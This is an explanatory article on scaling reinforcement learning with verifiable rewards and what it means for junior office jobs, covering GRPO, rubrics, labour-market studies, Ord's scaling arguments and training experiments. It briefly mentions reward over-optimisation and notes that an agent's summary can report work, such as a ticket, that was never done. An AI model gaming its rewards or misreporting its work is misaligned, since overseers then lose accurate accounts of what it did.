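# Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and the automation of junior knowledge work

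## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now use RL heavily on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as writing code that must pass tests. Some of these developers, and some economists, expect that enough RL on office work will make a model as dependable as a junior employee, and that firms will then hire fewer beginners. Others reply that people will keep these jobs because models will still make some errors, and finding those errors costs money.

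### How a language model is made

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages that follow pretraining, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law.

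Instruction tuning turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good responses. People then compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and RL trains the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, using roughly 10,000 example responses and preference data on about 33,000 prompts. These steps produce instruction-following, which means doing what a request asks, including its stated constraints. A known weakness is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert regards some over-optimisation (high scores earned in ways nobody wanted) as inevitable with a target this soft.

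The newest stage of training replaces the predicted preference with a check on the outcome, such as whether a test passes or an answer matches. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. The term dates from late 2024 and Tülu 3, an openly documented model for which Lambert and his colleagues ran this stage on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous in January 2025, though its RL stage took only some 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. RL's share has grown a good deal since. According to Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook of failed training runs, models learn form from examples, taste from preferences scored by a learned judge, and judgement from verifiable rewards scored by a program. By September 2026, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) described RL with verifiable rewards as the method of choice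 for eliciting reasoning, and noted its spread to work that no program can fully grade.

### One training step on a folder of invoices

To practise office work, a model needs an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools, tasks and a scoring rule. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as files or a browser. One of its requests is to match invoices against purchase orders before posting them. Suppose a folder holds six invoices, the matching purchase orders and the warehouse's delivery records. One invoice bills for 120 units, but the warehouse received 100. Another repeats a bill the firm has already paid. The agent should post the other four invoices, hold these two and report why.

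The model makes, say, eight attempts from the same starting point, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. After each attempt, a program checks the ledger and the list of reported discrepancies. The persuasiveness of the closing message doesn't affect the score because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a booking summary can describe a ticket that was never issued. Suppose two attempts get everything right and score 1, while the other six score 0.

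The adjustment depends on how each attempt did relative to the group. In GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the formula is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training program then makes the tokens in the two good attempts somewhat more likely and those in the six bad ones somewhat less likely, with a limit on how far a single step can move the model. Every token in an attempt receives the same credit, pointless detours included. Only repetition over many tasks separates the useful steps from the rest, and Lambert notes that a run can go over the same few problems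 hundreds or thousands of times.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore often select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts in about two groups out of three, so training has few chances to correct its remaining mistakes and make it more dependable. One remedy is to keep making the tasks harder, which *Skill2Env* (AllSpark Team, 2026) does automatically by revising any task on which a test model scores above 0.7.

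Much office work has no single right answer, and for that developers use a rubric, a list of specific criteria against which to mark the work. In *Skill2Env* each criterion carries a weight, the weights sum to one, and the reward is the weighted average. Programs check the criteria they can, and a language model judges the rest. If the correct postings count for 0.5, the discrepancy report for 0.3 and the clarity of a covering note for 0.2, an attempt with the right postings, no report and a middling note scores 0.6, where a pass/fail check would have given it nothing. That is a richer signal, though the judged portion brings back some of the softness that verifiable rewards had removed. (The AllSpark Team used its scores to pick 1,500 good attempts for another model to imitate, which is supervised training. The same kind of environment can also supply rewards for RL.)

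### What a junior employee does beyond the instructions

A trainee in an accounts department who is given the same folder asks which price applies if a purchase order lists two. If the warehouse system is down, the trainee reports it instead of guessing what to post. Within a few months the trainee knows which supplier always bills freight separately and which manager wants to see anything unusual, and some years later the trainee runs the department.

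RL can train part of this. A designer can put an unclear request or a faulty tool into an environment and score how the model responds, and *Skill2Env* already includes tasks with unstated rules that the model has to infer. Zhu and colleagues tested something close to noticing an obstacle. In twelve of their 24 task types, the first attempt to change a record returned an ambiguous status, and in half of those runs the change had silently failed. Fifteen open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) completed 70 of 180 runs under ordinary conditions but only 14 of 180 when the change had failed. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached the ambiguous reply, the model neither successfully looked up the affected record nor successfully retried. The test left out the leading closed models and ran each case once, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the best systems. The test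 does show that a program can grade this kind of behavior, which means developers can train models on it.

Reinforcement learning is less suited to teaching a model a firm's habits or preparing it for a senior role, because the score comes at the end of one episode, while the benefit of that learning appears over months or years. A deployed model's internal settings normally stay the same until its developer releases a new version, so what it learns about a firm has to be stored in notes and files that it rereads. A firm that pays a trainee to reconcile invoices also gets an experienced accountant later, which a comparison of invoices alone leaves out.

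### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the claim about junior jobs runs as follows.

1. Developers can turn much junior work into tasks with checkable outcomes.
2. More RL raises the success rate on those tasks.
3. The gains carry over to work that is unlike the training tasks or only loosely specified. This is transfer.
4. Residual error, the share of tasks a model still gets wrong after training, falls to the level of a junior employee's.
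5. The total cost of using the model, checking included, falls below the cost of employing the junior.

The conclusion is that firms hire fewer juniors.

In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains what the opening premise requires. He argues that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI will do well. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). The folder of invoices meets all three conditions, while a first meeting with an anxious client meets none.

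*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimates how open jobs across the US economy are to reinforcement learning (RL). A language model rated 17,951 work tasks on eight ten-point scales, including how well the result can be verified and how easily the setting can be simulated. Physical tasks were given zero. Data entry keyers, proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks scored highest, at 74 to 76 out of 100, which supports the claim that RL could automate junior knowledge work. The breakdown by seniority supports it less. Entry-level positions averaged 37.0, mid-level positions 42.9 and executives 34.2, so on this index mid-level work is more open to RL than entry-level work. Cleaning and kitchen work, which scores zero, probably lowers the entry-level average. The index also gives every position the score of its whole occupation, so it cannot separate a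 trainee accountant's tasks from a partner's. Two other language models ranked the occupations in nearly the same order, which suggests the ratings are consistent but doesn't show that training would succeed on the high-scoring tasks. Verification was among the lowest-scoring of the eight scales.

The argument depends most on transfer. Without it, developers must build an environment for every variety of junior work, and the cost of building them reduces the saving. Lambert reports that improvements on training questions generalise to new questions and to some new domains, and most of the disagreement is about how far they extend to new domains. Residual error and cost trade off against each other. A firm can accept a model that errs more often than a trainee if a supervisor can spot the mistakes at a glance, but a model that errs less often may still be a worse bargain if someone has to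 redo each reconciliation to find the errors.

The conclusion can also be true even if the premises are false. Firms may cut junior hiring because interest rates rose, or because managers expect AI capabilities that don't exist yet. A fall in hiring is therefore weak evidence about what RL can do unless other evidence connects the two.

### Who holds it

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported from an interview with him that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, that is, by some point between May 2026 and May 2030. The quoted words are the reporters' paraphrase. The forecast includes no probability and no definition of an entry-level job. Researchers usually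 define entry-level workers as people in the first years of a career, and many use ages 22 to 25 as a proxy.

Axios also described how firms were expected to stop opening new positions first, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace existing staff. If that is right, the first sign would be fewer job openings rather than layoffs, which is why findings of a widening gap for young workers have drawn so much attention. Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, warned the same month that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder", including the document review through which young lawyers used to learn their trade.

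Amodei's emphasis has since shifted back and forth. An essay in January 2026 repeated the same share and range and called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May Amodei stressed that automation multiplies what each worker can produce, and in June argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Amodei's colleagues also differ. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told an interviewer in 2025 to expect a "drop in white-collar workers" within two to five years even if AI progress stalled (Fortune, 2025). Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. In September Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption, and the headline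 of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) refers to a loss of that size within four years.

The May 2025 forecast does not specify a training method. The link to RL is clearer in what companies are building. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a report that OpenAI expects the whole economy "to become a Reinforcement Learning Machine", with models training on recordings of professionals at work. Meta has begun capturing its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to train agents. Start-ups such as Mechanize build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat account and a browser, where a model can practise a white-collar job from start to finish.

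### Automating a task and removing a job

The argument draws a conclusion about jobs from five premises about tasks. A job consists of many tasks, and AI rarely covers all of them. McCrory reports that O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, contains no occupation for which Claude handles every task.

The effect on the job then depends on demand. Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. The arithmetic is sound, but everyone stays employed only if customers want ten times the output. If they want three times as much, the firm needs fewer than a third of its former staff. Economists call the favourable case the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Juniors face a further difficulty because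 the remaining 10% may consist of checking the model's work, which a firm may prefer to give to someone with experience. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink therefore do not treat their index as a forecast of employment. They add that the wages saved have to cover the cost of building the environment, and that related new tasks may appear.

### Exposure scores and difference-in-differences

Most labour-market studies of AI begin by sorting occupations by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, speed up or learn. The most widely cited version is from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human annotators and GPT-4 labelled each task E1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, E2 if that would require additional software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. The main score is the share of E1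 tasks plus half the share of E2 tasks. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. By this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in those with more than half exposed.

The score is designed not to distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. If a task takes half as long, the worker may become redundant or just work faster. The labels also depend on judgement, and the human annotators and GPT-4 agreed about 66% of the time on the main score. Eloundou and colleagues concede that a list of tasks may omit skills that a job tacitly requires, which for a junior would include much of the asking and reporting described above.

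Economists often use such a score in difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If employment in highly exposed occupations falls by 3% after the release of ChatGPT while employment in less exposed ones rises by 2%, the estimated effect is −5 percentage points. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, applies the method to 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, with exposure measured by how people use Claude. It estimates a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations after 2023 and detects no effect on employment.

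The subtraction removes shocks that hit both groups equally, such as a general recession, but not those that fall mainly on the exposed group. The estimate therefore measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That is a strong assumption for these years, because the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 hit software companies especially hard, and their staff are among the most exposed.

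## The theoretical case for and against scaling reinforcement learning

Developers can always spend more computing power (compute) on RL, so the forecast about junior jobs depends partly on how much extra training can improve a model. Optimists expect that enough varied practice will make a model competent at office work in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made the best-known case against this. He argues that each attempt teaches a model very little, and that further gains will soon cost more than any company can pay. Since late 2025, several research groups have fitted curves to data from long training runs, and their results are relevant to both views.

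### Practice on checkable work

Karpathy bases his claim that verifiability predicts what AI will do well on a comparison with programming. Programmers write out the rules in ordinary software, whereas in what he calls Software 2.0 they specify an objective and training searches for a program that meets it. In the post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy says the question for any job is how far an AI can "practice" it, so he wants environments to be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

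The claim that developers can train models on verifiable tasks leaves open how far the resulting skills extend beyond those tasks. In a 2026 talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said, "If you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly," and he expects models to struggle elsewhere. He also thinks that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated. On that view, payroll would be automated early, because a wrong payslip is easy to detect, and client meetings would be automated late. Developers' priorities also matter, since a model may still struggle with a checkable task if nobody has trained it on that task.

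### Mechanize and the comparison with GPT-3

Mechanize, a start-up that builds virtual workplaces, has made a more ambitious case. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers trained a language model on general text and then adapted it separately to each task. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the request, and it often beat the specially adapted models. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that RL is still at its pre-GPT-3 stage, in which developers train on a few narrow environments and get skills that fail outside them. They predict that thousands of varied environments would bring a similar jump in generality. A month earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had called poor generalisation "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms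 problem".

Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of how much practice this would take on DeepSeek's R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would occupy a person for about six years without a break. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, the usual unit of training compute). A run a thousand times larger would use about as much compute as pretraining a leading model. If developers repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, and Barnett and colleagues settle on 10,000 years as the order of magnitude. They estimate that about as much human work went into the video game GTA V.

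To get that many tasks, they propose "replication training", in which an agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original serves as the answer key. For a payroll program, the grader could feed both versions the same timesheets and compare the payslips. Barnett and colleagues expect such tasks to teach a model to read long instructions closely, follow them without error, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep working when the result merely looks good enough, all of which a supervisor would want from a trainee.

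Erdil and colleagues admit that replication training has several limits. Comprehensive tests take a lot of engineering to write, and programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of labour, because a model could become an excellent coder and remain poor at management or at planning outside software. They add that it is hard to score an agent on open-ended instructions from a customer who has no full specification in mind, or on whether its code will be easy to maintain. The difficulty with open-ended instructions is a serious gap for junior work, because a replication task supplies the full specification and so gives the model no practice in finding out what a vague request means.

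The comparison with GPT-3 is also weaker for office work than for software. GPT-3 was trained on text that already existed, and there is a great deal of existing software to copy, but there is no comparable public store of invoice folders with answer keys. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, each new skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and rubrics, and the industry that supplies them earns billions of dollars a year. If developers still have to buy training material for each skill, RL has not yet produced the kind of generality seen in GPT-3. Developers also don't always use the environments they buy for RL. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that supervised training is more practical when good examples are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to get. One founder in the industry told Epoch AI that labs trailing the frontier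 tend to prefer supervised training.

Mechanize sells RL environments, so its estimate of how many the field needs is also an estimate of demand for its own product. Both essays end with an invitation to apply for a job at the company.

### Whether better environments would speed progress up

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that training environments matter but doubts that better ones will bring a sudden jump in AI progress. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he responds to the claim that developers have so far trained on poor environments and will leap ahead once they have good ones. He argues that the trend already includes this kind of improvement. Steady progress in AI comes from a long series of advances, many of which look like breakthroughs to the people working on them, and progress would have slowed without them.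 Better environments probably drove a good part of the gains of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements should continue the trend.

That is little comfort to junior employees, because AI is improving quickly. In Greenblatt's extrapolation from September 2025, AI completes half of all month-long software tasks within three years, provided that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check.

His budget figures can be used to check whether Mechanize's proposal is plausible. A developer that spent $1 billion could buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, and $100 is roughly the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time. Ten thousand years of continuous work spread over 10 million environments is about nine hours per environment, so an engineer would have to produce nine hours of gradable tasks for every hour of labour. That is conceivable if one design yields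 many variants or if AI does much of the building. Greenblatt expected this kind of AI help to grow gradually and thought it would be perhaps three years before models could build good environments mostly by themselves. *Skill2Env*, which revises its own tasks when they become too easy, automated part of the job within a year of his post.

### One bit per attempt

Ord's first argument concerns how much a model can learn from a pass or a fail. He sets it out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

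$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a 50% success rate this is exactly 1, the most that a pass-or-fail score can carry. At 10% it is about 0.47, because failure was the likely result anyway.

The model must generate a whole attempt to get that fraction of a bit. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for an attempt at the reasoning problems used with the first wave of such models, since R1 used about 12,000 on competition mathematics. He guesses a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

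| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token (10,000 tokens) | Bits per token (1 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 0.00000047 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 |

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one can provide at most roughly 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can guess much of what comes next. By that estimate, even at a 50% success rate, RL provides 30,000 times less information per token on the shorter attempts and 3 million times less on the longer ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that RL also uses hardware much less efficiently, because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time instead of processing text that already exists.

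The bottom row of the table matters most for junior work. Ord notes in a footnote that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and that to reach them a model may have to train on tasks it already does well. At a 99% success rate, all eight attempts would be correct in about 92% of the groups in the invoice example, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

The start of training is also difficult. The Dwarkesh Podcast considers a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and assumes that every tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of compute. Each attempt then yields almost no information for most of the run, and RL compares well with pretraining only briefly near the end. This is one reason Erdil and colleagues want to begin with examples from human professionals, so that the model gets some rewards from the start.

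Ord treats his figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, not estimates of what it does learn, and he notes that some bits are more valuable than others. Information about whether a reconciliation balanced is always relevant to doing reconciliations, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. His best guess about why RL has still worked so well is that it trades breadth for depth. DeepMind's Go program, for example, became far better than any human at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. If he is right, a model trained on invoices will become excellent at invoices and gain little elsewhere, a prediction that experiments on transfer can test.

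Partial credit is the obvious way to get more information from each attempt. If the three criteria in the invoice rubric, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, are each pass or fail, independent of the others, with even odds, the three marks carry 3 bits in total. Adding them into one score reduces this to 2.75 bits, because 0.5 could mean correct postings alone or a good report and covering note with the wrong postings. That is nearly three times the signal of a single pass or fail, but the shortfall is a factor of 30,000 or more. Rubrics probably help more by giving the model something to learn from when complete success is rare.

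### Ten thousand times the compute

The second argument is about how much compute it takes to improve a model. A developer can raise a model's score with more RL or by letting the model reason longer before it answers. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, which is the compute used each time someone runs the model. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

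He reads this from charts that OpenAI published. The main one appeared in September 2024 with o1, the company's first reasoning model. Its two panels plot accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Both panels span a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and extra RL raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the climb from 20% to 80% takes four factors of ten instead of two. (The raw readings for RL would give about 4,300-fold, so 10,000 is a round number for a slope read by eye.)

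A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows a similar slope. Accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across the two models. Ord also uses charts of scores against the number of tokens a model writes. With about ten times as much RL, o3 matches o1 using a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matches o3 with a third of the tokens on a coding test and a science test. This comparison is weaker support because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and assumes another tenfold increase.

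Scaling RL was nevertheless cheap at first, because developers started from so little. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total training cost goes up by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord calculates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which he considers infeasible. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the original version of the argument, posted in October 2025, Ord expected one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. The November paper allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

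The shortage of information does not by itself explain the poor scaling. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. Only an inefficiency that grows during training can flatten the curve, as Ord has accepted.

Lengthening attempts could flatten the returns to compute. As R1 trained, its attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in line with the number of training steps. If length rises in proportion to steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If ability depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then adds half as much ability as it would with fixed-length attempts. A developer can limit the length of attempts, so this part of the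 problem may be fixable. More environments would also ease any flattening caused by practising on too few problems.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's numbers. It agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make use of longer reasoning, but says the data on RL scaling are thin because Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November paper, however, reproduces a version of the o1 chart with relative figures, which confirms the factor of 100. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL more efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and algorithms and environments have probably improved since.

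Epoch AI also argues that the compute cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, so a task that is expensive today because it needs long reasoning may not stay expensive. That answers Ord's worry about running costs, but not whether more RL can remove the errors that longer reasoning does not.

### Curves with a ceiling

Ord remarks that his straight lines are presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve. The method that Epoch AI compared with GRPO comes from a project that set out to measure the whole S. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs and described each one by the formula

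$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the success rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every hundred steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the second 50,000 and put the ceiling on the model's score at 0.645. A power law, the type of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted from almost the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem. If they had left out the earliest part of the run, the power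 law would have predicted 0.74. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a half-finished run appears to be on course for a perfect score.

Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer reasoning, larger batches and a different loss function (the formula that turns scores into adjustments) also helped. A much larger model beat the small one's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Other changes, such as how the program averages and normalises scores, mostly affected speed. However, when Khatri and colleagues removed single ingredients from their final recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, so the division between the two kinds of change is not clean.

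*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) divides these factors somewhat differently. It lists the training data, their coverage and the quality of the verifier among the things that can change the ceiling, and the loss function among those that mainly affect speed. If it is right about data, Mechanize and Ord are partly discussing different quantities. New environments would raise $A$, while Ord's charts show how steeply models improved when trained on the environments OpenAI had at the time.

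In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without a run long enough to reach it. They trained small language models on chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and RL, and fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale instead of estimating a ceiling. The lines were steeper for models with more pretraining, and a smaller experiment in mathematics gave the same result. As the total compute for one of their models grew, the optimal share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. Better pretraining therefore improves the return on RL compute, whereas Ord's rule of thumb suggests a fixed rate.

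Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports that, for a commercial model, success on the training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy on tasks kept out of training rose smoothly. This is good evidence that large RL runs have become predictable. They still require a lot of compute, because on a logarithmic trend each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

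Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the straight line and the S-curve most directly, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics plus a small amount of coding, fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning. Since 5,000 extra problems were enough to change which curve fitted, a forecast for one set of office tasks may be of little use for predicting another.

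### The errors that remain

Rearranging the formula shows what a ceiling means for residual error:

$$1 - R(C) = (1 - A) + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}$$

As training continues, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant. The first term was 0.355 for the 100,000-hour run, so more training of the same kind would have left that model failing more than a third of the time.

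At high success rates, a small difference in the ceiling can determine whether a model ever matches a human. Suppose a trainee gets 5% of reconciliations wrong, and a model starts with a 60% success rate and improves with $B = 1$. The model matches the trainee at 17.5 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ if its ceiling is 0.97, but never does if its ceiling is 0.94. Khatri and colleagues put the uncertainty in their own ceilings at ±0.02. With that margin the two cases overlap, so a developer might be unable to tell them apart early in a run. Their experiments also searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, well below this range.

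The same average success rate can also reflect very different patterns of error. A model with a success rate of 64.5% might solve about two-thirds of the problems every time and the rest never, or it might have the same chance on every problem. A supervisor could manage the first kind of model by keeping certain tasks away from it, but would have to check everything the second kind did. RL seems to push models towards the first pattern. Cheng and colleagues most often found that a trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, although both figures rose on a planning puzzle where the original model rarely succeeded. In the chess experiments, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong ones, and a model will tend to repeat a reinforced error on a second attempt.

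One part of the recipe used by Khatri and colleagues shows how a model's average performance can improve without a matching gain in dependability. To save compute, they permanently dropped any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. In their tests, this raised the ceiling on average performance. But the model stopped training on problems it could still fail up to 10% of the time, so any further improvement on them had to come from training on other problems. A developer that wants 99% reliability at posting invoices would probably have to keep such tasks in training and accept the poor return that Ord describes.

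The formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, so none of these ceilings is a limit on AI in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that some tasks quickly reach a stable ceiling that depends on model size, while the ceiling in mathematics has kept moving. Office tasks could fit either pattern, and performance on them may not follow a smooth curve at all. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and predicted their performance at up to 100 times the compute. In one of the two games, however, the best model size shrank for a stretch as compute grew, and they argue from this that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. A developer would have to run the training to find out how performance on a new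 kind of office task scales.

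## What training experiments show about instruction-following and workplace tasks

Several companies have run this kind of training on simulated office work and published the scores. They started from open-weight models that trailed the best closed ones, so the change in each score is more informative than the score itself. Most of these companies sell training tasks or environments, which gives them a reason to publish the runs that went well.

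### Surge AI's simulated computer shop

Surge AI sells expert-written tasks, rubrics and RL environments to companies that train models. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes how its researchers trained a model to do customer support at Corecraft Computers, a fictional online retailer of PC parts. The simulated firm has 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 records, which cover customers, orders, shipments, warranties and company policies. The researchers deliberately included conflicting timestamps, incomplete entries and searches that can cut off their results without warning.

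The model was GLM 4.6, an open-weight model from China. It went through 1,000 training tasks once, making 16 attempts at each task, with every attempt in its own copy of the firm. Another language model graded each final response against a rubric that an expert had written for that task. One criterion, for example, required the response to identify that a power supply was too weak for the customer's graphics card. The reward was the share of criteria met, and the training algorithm was a version of GRPO.

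Mehta and colleagues then tested the trained model on 150 tasks held out of training, and passed a response only if it met every criterion. The pass rate rose from 25.37% before training to 36.76% after. On the same tasks, GPT-5.1 passed 36.86% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 33.49%, so training on a thousand tasks brought an open model to about the level of some of the strongest models of late 2025. With 150 test tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about four points. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the trained model still failed 63% of the tasks.

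The model also improved on tests Surge did not build. BFCL Parallel requires several correct software calls at once, τ²-Bench Retail simulates conversations with shoppers, and Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, such as grading coursework or matching stock records between databases. The last column below is calculated from the scores.

| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
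|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 15% |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | 50% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 8% |

The gains on the three outside benchmarks are similar in points (4.5, 7.4 and 6.8), but the reductions in failures, which a supervisor has to deal with, differ a lot. Training halved the errors on short, exact requests and removed about one in twelve on Toolathlon's long tasks. Toolathlon is also the best evidence of transfer among the three, because τ²-Bench Retail tests nearly the same job as Corecraft.

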